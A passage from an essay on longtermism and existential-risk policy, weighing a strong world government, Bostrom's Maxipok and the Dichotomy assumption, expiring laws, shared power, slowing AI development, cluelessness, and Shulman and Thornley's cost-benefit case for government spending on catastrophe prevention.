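(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

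The government would break even if the risk it removed were 5%, since a 95% chance of a future worth 1 is also worth 0.95. The break-even risk is higher if another civilization might replace humanity. With MacAskill's figure of a 75% chance of an equally good replacement, extinction would reduce the expected value of the future by only 0.25, so the break-even risk would be 20%.

The answer also depends on what happens after this century. Suppose that bioterrorism carried a 1% risk of extinction in every century and that all other dangers together added 0.1%. In Thorstad's model with a constant value per century, a future without the government would be worth about 90 times the value of one century. With the government, only the 0.1% risk would remain, and the future would be worth about 949 times as much as one century even after the 5% reduction, making the government by far the better choice.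 MacAskill and Assadi's example is a good objection to accepting a permanent loss for temporary protection, but it has little bearing on a danger that never goes away.

Real governments would also have more than two choices. Bostrom suggests starting with measures for particular technologies, such as background checks for people who work in certain laboratories. Governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anybody buy the machines. These controls would not help against a weapon that anyone could make from common materials. But if they removed most of the risk with little loss of freedom, as in the last row of the table, they would be better than doing nothing or forming a world government.

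### Bostrom's rule

Under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, people should choose the strong world government. It removes a 1% chance of extinction, and the 5% loss of value it brings is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

The rule would give the opposite answer if the government instead had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent, worthless tyranny and otherwise did no harm. Its expected value would again be 0.95, but it would add five points of existential risk while removing one, so someone following the rule should reject it. Maxipok can therefore account for Caplan's fear, but not for a certain, moderate loss of the same expected size.

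Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the two-outcome assumption "Dichotomy". In its precise form, Dichotomy means that whatever people do now, nearly all likely futures fall into one of two groups, one worth about zero and the other worth some very high amount. Differences within each group must also be very small compared with the difference between the groups. Almost all the value of a good action would then come from moving the world from the bad group to the good one.

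The world government would cause a 5% loss for certain, and would prevent an extinction that had only a 1% chance of happening, so the loss is too large to ignore even if 5% sounds small on this view. The rule gives the right answer in this case only if Dichotomy implies that the permanent loss is far smaller than 5%, or that the loss fades.

One defence is Bostrom's suggestion that sufficiently good civilizations gradually approach the best possible path. The effects of the world government would then fade as later generations reformed it. The defence would also hold if cultural evolution pushed every surviving civilization towards the same mediocre end, because only survival would then make a difference.

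A strong world government is a difficult case for this defence, because its strength could prevent reform. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that a dictator with no rivals would face no evolutionary pressure. People who expected moral arguments to change their minds could even irreversibly commit their resources to their present aims. Convergence might still happen in a free society, but that would be a reason to protect its freedom.

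Another defence assumes that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi consider a future in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, with little suffering among them or among animals. They say they would not give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future was. If such a society is close to the upper limit, very different futures could be almost equally good.

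A simple formula shows how this would change the case for the world government. Suppose that value is W/(W + 1), where W is total well-being. Value then rises towards 1 as well-being grows, but never reaches it. If W is 99, value is 0.99. If the government reduced well-being by 5%, W would fall to about 94 and value would fall to about 0.989. The loss would be about 0.0005, whereas removing a 1% risk of extinction would add about 0.0099.

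However, the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get close to it, and high enough that the world is not close to it already. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a floor, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a low ceiling and badness has no floor, a future that filled the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach with suffering would be so bad that even a minuscule chance of it could outweigh everything good. Human survival might then be bad in expectation, and someone who held this view would have reason to favour extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

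A further defence is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the others, perhaps a thousand times better. Any future without those uses would then be worth almost nothing by comparison, whether or not it had a strong world government. Dostoevsky wrote that a person might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way. Human experiences may also be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.

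MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best uses are so much better, but they argue that Dichotomy would not follow even if they were, because different groups might divide up space. If people devoted to the best use controlled 30% of it, and everyone else's use was worth a thousandth as much, the future would achieve

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.3007

or about 30% of its possible value. A world government that changed the first group's share by a few percentage points would change the value of the future by nearly as much.

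Uncertainty about Dichotomy also weakens the case for the rule. Suppose the government would cause no loss if Dichotomy were true and a 5% loss if it were false. Someone 50% confident in Dichotomy would expect a 2.5% loss, which is still more than the 1% gain. They would have to be more than 80% confident to choose the government. They might need less confidence if the stakes were much higher under Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi are wary of that argument, because anyone who accepts it may also have to base their choices on ever more extreme and unlikely theories.

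### How much room there is for improvement

If moderate differences between futures matter, making a surviving civilization better could be worth more than saving it. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century without a catastrophe that removes almost all value, and that the future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as the best would raise it to 80%. Improving surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as removing all the risk.

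The comparison depends heavily on what counts as the best feasible future. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define it as a future so good that only one outcome in 10,000 would be better. By that standard, even a very good future can look poor. MacAskill also thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives is probably harder than making survival more likely, and he says only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

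William MacAskill wants society to aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition in which it can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be, rather than choose an ideal society now. Viatopia would probably involve very low existential risk, many competing moral views, and careful decisions that leave many futures open. The difficulty is achieving such low risk without creating an institution that suppresses those views or closes off those futures.

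### Laws that expire and power that is shared

One proposal in MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, is to make major laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, though he warns that some of his proposals may turn out to be misguided or even harmful. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Countries started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and these took effect four years later.

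An expiry date would make a strong world government much less dangerous if the government obeyed it, but a ruler with an AI-controlled army could ignore it. Expiry can also end protection that the world still needs, as it did in February 2026 when New START lapsed without a replacement. If a ban on dangerous weapons needed renewal every 20 years, and each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the ban would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to decisions that people do not yet know how to make, such as what rights to give AI systems, than to bans meant to prevent human extinction.

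Sharing power among several states would make it harder for any one of them to impose its values. Forethought suggests that a group of countries could develop AGI together. Alternatively, American allies could build more data centres and advanced chip factories, so that the United States would depend on them. MacAskill thinks sharing would also be in the leading state's interest if advanced AI made everyone much richer, because 80% of a huge fortune is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

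But a joint project could become the single point of failure it was meant to prevent. If it were the only organisation with superintelligence, whoever captured it might control the world, so Davidson and his co-authors' worries about AI-enabled coups would apply especially to it. Several projects would avoid this danger but would be more likely to race one another.

Shared control also makes it harder to act quickly. Bostrom proposes that a surveillance system should operate only when several independent parties give permission. Suppose five parties must all agree, and each independently has a 20% chance of approving an abusive use of the system and a 5% chance of blocking a necessary one. The chance that all five approve an abusive use is then about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one blocks a necessary use is about 23%.

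| Keys needed | Chance that an abusive use goes ahead | Chance that a necessary use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Almost zero |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

Requiring all five keys almost rules out abuse, but it would be reckless if one missed attack could kill everyone. Three keys look like a reasonable compromise here. In practice, though, the parties would not be independent, because a crisis or a shared ideology could lead them all to agree.

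### Delaying claims on space and slowing AI

Governments could also put off dividing up space, for which Forethought gives two reasons. A country or company that seized the solar system's resources first could gain about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and outgrow its rivals without fighting them. How people divide other star systems could matter for even longer. A treaty might ban claims outside the solar system that lack international agreement, or set limits that took effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

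These rules would be easy to agree to now, because hardly anyone expects to need them soon. For the same reason, few officials take them seriously, and the United States currently gives private companies very wide freedom to extract resources in space. The temptation to break the rules would be greatest when they began to matter, because the first to break them might become too powerful to punish. A delay would also keep humanity on one planet for longer. That drawback is probably small this century, because settlements near the Earth would do little against the largest risks, but it would grow if the delay lasted many centuries.

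Slowing AI development could give people more time to make several of these decisions. MacAskill thinks leaders in both the United States and China would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because it could threaten their positions. Each country could promise to limit the number of power stations or chips it builds a year, and keep to that limit as long as the other did.

Software would be much harder to limit. If AI systems could improve themselves quickly on existing computers, a country that secretly broke an agreement might overtake the other before anyone noticed. Forethought suggests that a country with a large lead could slow down on its own. But that lead would also make it easier for the country to dominate everyone else, so a measure that reduced the risk of an AI takeover could increase the risk of permanent rule by one government.

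Delay can also prolong exposure to other dangers. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover if development continues at its present pace, and 8% if governments delay it by ten years. Suppose too that AI would end all other existential risks as soon as people had developed it safely. Without a delay, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the other risks add up to 0.1% a year, the chance with a delay is

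0.999^10 × 0.92 ≈ 0.911

or 91.1%, so waiting is worthwhile. If they add up to 0.3% a year, it is 89.3%, and waiting makes things slightly worse. The break-even rate is about 0.22% a year. Ord's estimates for this century imply a little under 0.1% a year from everything except AI, which favours waiting if ten years would really reduce the risk of takeover by two points.

The calculation probably exaggerates the harm of delay. Safe AI probably wouldn't end the risks of war and pandemics immediately, so people would face some of them whether or not they waited. If AI made it easier to design pathogens, slowing its development would reduce that risk too. But the calculation also leaves out politics. In ten years, rival governments might agree on how to share power, or one of them might become a dictatorship and then help decide how the world uses AGI.

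## Whether the case depends on the distant future at all

The long-run case depends on the assumptions that a longer future would be good and that people can tell which actions make a good future more likely. Both assumptions are open to doubt, but neither matters to someone who wants to prevent a pandemic simply because it could kill billions of people alive now.

### Whether it matters that future people exist

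Suppose a pathogen made everyone permanently infertile but did no other harm. People now alive would live normal lifespans, and humanity would be gone in a little over a century. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, this would be almost as bad as a disease that killed everybody, because nearly all of the loss would be the happy lives that never began. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born are not worse off. The only victims would be the living, who would lose the children they wanted and grow old as the population shrank.

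Suppose a government could either cut the chance of this disease by one in a million or use the same money to save 1,000 people now. If the future would otherwise hold 10^14 happy lives, the total view counts the cut as worth 100 million lives and favors it. On the person-affecting view, even if infertility were a tenth as bad as death for each of eight billion people, the cut would be worth only 800 lives, so the government should save the 1,000.

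Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument about extinction may work only on controversial views of this kind. But there are other reasons to think extinction would be especially bad. In *The Precipice*, Ord also appeals to the past, and someone might think that people owe it to earlier generations not to let everything they built come to nothing. This reason to avoid extinction would not get stronger as the number of people who might live increased.

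Someone can also agree that happy lives count and still doubt that survival is good, because of the suffering it would bring. If 98% of future lives are worth 1 unit each and 2% are so miserable that each is worth −10, the average is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, and the future is well worth having. If suffering is given five times that weight, the average is 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02, and an empty world would be slightly better. Greaves and Tarsney list several philosophers who dispute that extinction would be bad, including David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Option value answers this worry only if the people in charge of a bad future would be willing to end it.

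Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens their case, since they propose to prevent catastrophes. This is right if extinction is the worst possible outcome. But if a future has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −500, a sufficiently risk-averse person could prefer extinction, which is certain to be worth 0, even though the future is worth 40 on average.

### Improving a future that will exist anyway

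These disputes matter less for an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship that leaves a large population behind. Someone who thinks the future will contain more misery than happiness still has a reason to make it less miserable. Greaves and MacAskill therefore consider their argument about AI more robust than the one about extinction.

Even this does not hold on some person-affecting views. A world dictatorship would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, the takeover would not have made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. On "narrow" person-affecting views, two outcomes cannot be compared if different people exist in them. Greaves and MacAskill find such views implausible because they imply that a thousand years of oppression would be no worse than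 a thousand years of freedom.

"Wide" views avoid this result by pairing people across the two outcomes. Suppose 10 billion people would live under the dictatorship, each with a well-being of 20, and 12 billion would live in a free world, each at 80. On a wide view, each of the 10 billion is paired with one of the 12 billion and counts as 60 units worse off. The remaining two billion don't count. So on this view, preventing the dictatorship is extremely important even though creating extra happy people has no value. But the pairing only works if both outcomes contain beings with well-being. If AI systems killed everyone and felt nothing themselves, a wide view would imply much the same about the takeover as about the infertility disease, apart from the killing.

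All of these views can still give future people equal weight. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument would fail with even a modest rate of pure time preference, the rate at which well-being counts for less simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, a life in a thousand years would count about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists 38% favoured a rate of zero.

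### Uncertainty that cancels

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody has any idea what most consequences of their actions will be. Even trivial actions, such as delaying a stranger, change who is later born. A theory that judges actions by all their consequences therefore seems unable to guide anyone. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, if such a theory were true, it would be almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.

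Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that the effects of an action do not die away over time, because changing which child is conceived leads to more such changes. Nor do the good and bad effects add up to roughly nothing. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will typically be around +100 or −100. This could easily outweigh the good of helping somebody across a road, so we can have hardly more than 50% confidence that helping will turn out better than not helping.

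However, the expected value of helping is positive. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The unknown effects therefore cancel out in expectation, leaving only the benefit to the person crossing the road.

Lenman objects that this relies on giving two possibilities equal probability just because we know of no reason to favour either. That principle can lead to contradictions. If somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, the chance of a red cover might seem to be one half (red or not red), but also one in ten (if there are ten possible colours). Greaves replies that the principle must be sound in some cases, since doctors rely on something like it whenever they interpret a medical trial, and that it is surely sound for two mirror-image stories about crossing a road.

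Other critics think Lenman is too pessimistic about what people can know. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown uses statistical theory to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, though any single action may turn out badly. A forum post, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, adds that our failure to foresee a consequence is no reason to think it does not matter.

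### Uncertainty that does not cancel

Greaves is much more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when there are some reasons to think an action's unforeseen effects would tend to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Malaria nets are her main example. Saving a child's life changes population size for decades, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Outside funding of clinics might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they balance.

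Preventing a great-power war raises the same problem on a larger scale. Peace would preserve science, trade and some trust between governments, but it might also let an AI arms race continue or give an oppressive government time to build AGI. A war could end in a tyranny or in a treaty that controls dangerous weapons. Suppose that avoiding a war would save 100 million lives, and that the future could hold 10^14 lives. If peace makes a good future two percentage points more likely, the expected benefit grows by two trillion lives, but if peace makes a good future one point less likely, the benefit shrinks by a trillion. Both figures are far larger than 100 million, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between them.

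It is often unclear which policy would prevent a war. A promise to defend an ally might deter an attack or provoke one. Disease surveillance is easier to judge, since it is hard to see how early detection would make human extinction more likely. Its long-run value still depends on whether survival is good, but that is mostly a disagreement about values. AI safety research is between the two in how easy it is to judge, because it could also help a dictator.

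Philosophers disagree about what to do when the signs are unclear. One answer is to act on a single best guess. Another is to represent our ignorance by a set of reasonable probability estimates. Under a permissive rule called maximality, an option is acceptable unless some alternative looks better on every estimate in the set. In the war example, the rule permits a long-run thinker to support the peace effort or do something else. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that many of the priority rankings proposed by effective altruists conflict with this apparently reasonable rule.

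Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, suggest setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding by the rest. In the war example, this means ignoring the trillions and counting the 100 million, which is also the common-sense approach. Kollin and colleagues conclude that the method favours helping people in the near future. Its main drawback is that it can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They argue that one natural way of applying it to a series of choices would at least prevent people from trading themselves into a worse position.

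Greaves and MacAskill don't think uncertainty defeats the long-run case. They concede that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without considering the benefits of science, and that we may be missing something just as important. But they think we can include a category for possibilities nobody has thought of and still act on our best estimates. For AI safety work to come out worse than malaria nets, one would have to assume, for example, 10^14 future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and that spending $1 billion would reduce that chance by a proportion of only 0.001%. They consider this combination unreasonable.

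That is a good reply to the complaint that the benefit might be tiny, but complex cluelessness is about whether there is a benefit at all. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be overly pessimistic to think that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This seems right for much technical research, but the same claim would be much bolder for most attempts to manage relations between rival powers.

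### Counting only people alive now

Lowering everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about eight million of the people alive today in expectation. Saving as many people with malaria nets, at $4,000 per life, would cost $32 billion. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* makes a similar calculation with a 3% chance of extinction this century and a population of ten billion, and gets 300 million expected deaths. 80,000 Hours thinks this is probably more deaths than malaria and other diseases of poverty will cause over the same period.

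Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether preventing catastrophes that kill at least five billion people would pass the tests that the American government already applies to road safety and pollution. They take their risk estimates for the next century from Ord's work, with 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

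They propose a programme costing less than $400 billion over a decade. About $300 billion would pay for defences against disease, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network for detecting new pathogens in waste water. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk and another $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

Shulman and Thornley price the benefit using the value of a statistical life, which officials estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Government analysts count later benefits for less, so Shulman and Thornley assume the whole benefit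 arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

| Assumption | Cautious version | More favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk over ten years | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | Under $400 billion | Under $400 billion |

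Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is the better estimate. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so even in the cautious version the programme is worth its cost without counting future generations or foreigners.

The weakest input is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and say it is plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the claim more than it supports it. They acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

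The starting risks are also disputed. The nuclear figure is based on the assumption that a full-scale war would kill five billion people, although Shulman himself expects a milder nuclear winter than the cited studies predict. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risks from AI and pathogens much lower, even for catastrophes that killed only a tenth of humanity. If the true risk of losing five billion people were 1% a century, it would be about 0.1% a decade, and the programme would have to eliminate it to achieve even the cautious cut.

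Putting a lower dollar value on life could also reverse the result. If each year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the cautious estimate of the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the $50,000 that American health analysts often cite, it falls to about $206 billion, and the programme as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and has not kept up with prices or incomes. They also believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

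The case for spending on disease is firmer because it does not depend on unprecedented events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The biological measures would cost about $30 billion a year and would presumably also reduce the danger from far worse diseases.

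### What the long run adds

A government that cared about the distant future as much as strong longtermism recommends would go much further. Shulman and Thornley imagine it building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization, paying scientists not to work on slightly risky technologies, and cutting pensions to fund all this. Voters would remove such a government from office. The standard argument for longtermism doesn't require such policies. Greaves and Tarsney point out that it could still be sound even if longtermist projects were no better than other good causes once they received 2% of world output. The more expansive view they describe would still favour longtermist projects when they received over 50% of world output. The $400 billion programme would take about 0.13% of American output each year.

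Shulman and Thornley argue that most of the extra money would achieve little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak permanently destroys civilization. The total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the other then removes only a quarter of a point, which is a reason to expect diminishing returns. Yet a longtermist who expects 10^14 future lives would value that last quarter-point at 250 billion lives, so it would be small only compared with the first cut.

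Short-term benefits alone would hardly justify refuges, for example, because they would save few of the people now alive but might allow civilization to recover. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges only as far as citizens want to. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to assume that future lives would be much better. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to try to change minds this way but accept the limits that voters set, partly so that the public need not fear what longtermists would do with power.

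Considering the long run also changes which dangers look most urgent. Each row of the table below shows the effect of cutting one risk by a tenth. The probabilities in the first three rows are the ones Shulman and Thornley take from Ord. The other figures are invented for illustration: a nuclear war kills five billion people, an existential pandemic kills eight billion, half of AI takeovers kill everyone, and a coup, which has a 5% chance of happening, kills a million people and permanently halves the value of the future.

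| Danger | Expected deaths prevented this century | Share of the future's value saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 25 million | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | 24 million | 0.3% |
| AI takeover | 40 million | 1% |
| Permanent dictatorship after a coup | 5,000 | 0.25% |

Judged by deaths alone, nuclear war and pandemics are equally important and the coup hardly matters. The pandemic becomes 30 times as important as the war once long-run effects are counted, with the coup not far behind the pandemic. The table probably understates the long-run importance of nuclear war, because it leaves out the other existential risks that a war would increase and the effect it might have on the societies that survived it.

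Counting only deaths also understates how much a coup would harm the living. If life under the dictator were a tenth worse for eight billion people, preventing a tenth of the risk would benefit them as much as saving about four million lives. Someone who does not care about the distant future could therefore have good reason to worry about a quiet seizure of power, but would have no reason to rank it alongside a pandemic that killed everyone.

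How much the case relies on the distant future depends on who is spending the money. The American government will pay millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, so it hardly needs to consider the distant future to justify preventing catastrophes. A donor who can save a child for $4,000 with malaria nets faces a much stricter test. Counting people in every country, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would save five million lives in the cautious version, which cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the cut were 0.5 points. The $20 billion for AI and nuclear work would match malaria nets only if it alone achieved the whole 0.1-point cut. Unless donors can find unusually cheap ways to reduce these risks, those who choose this work over malaria nets need to count benefits to the distant future to justify that choice.
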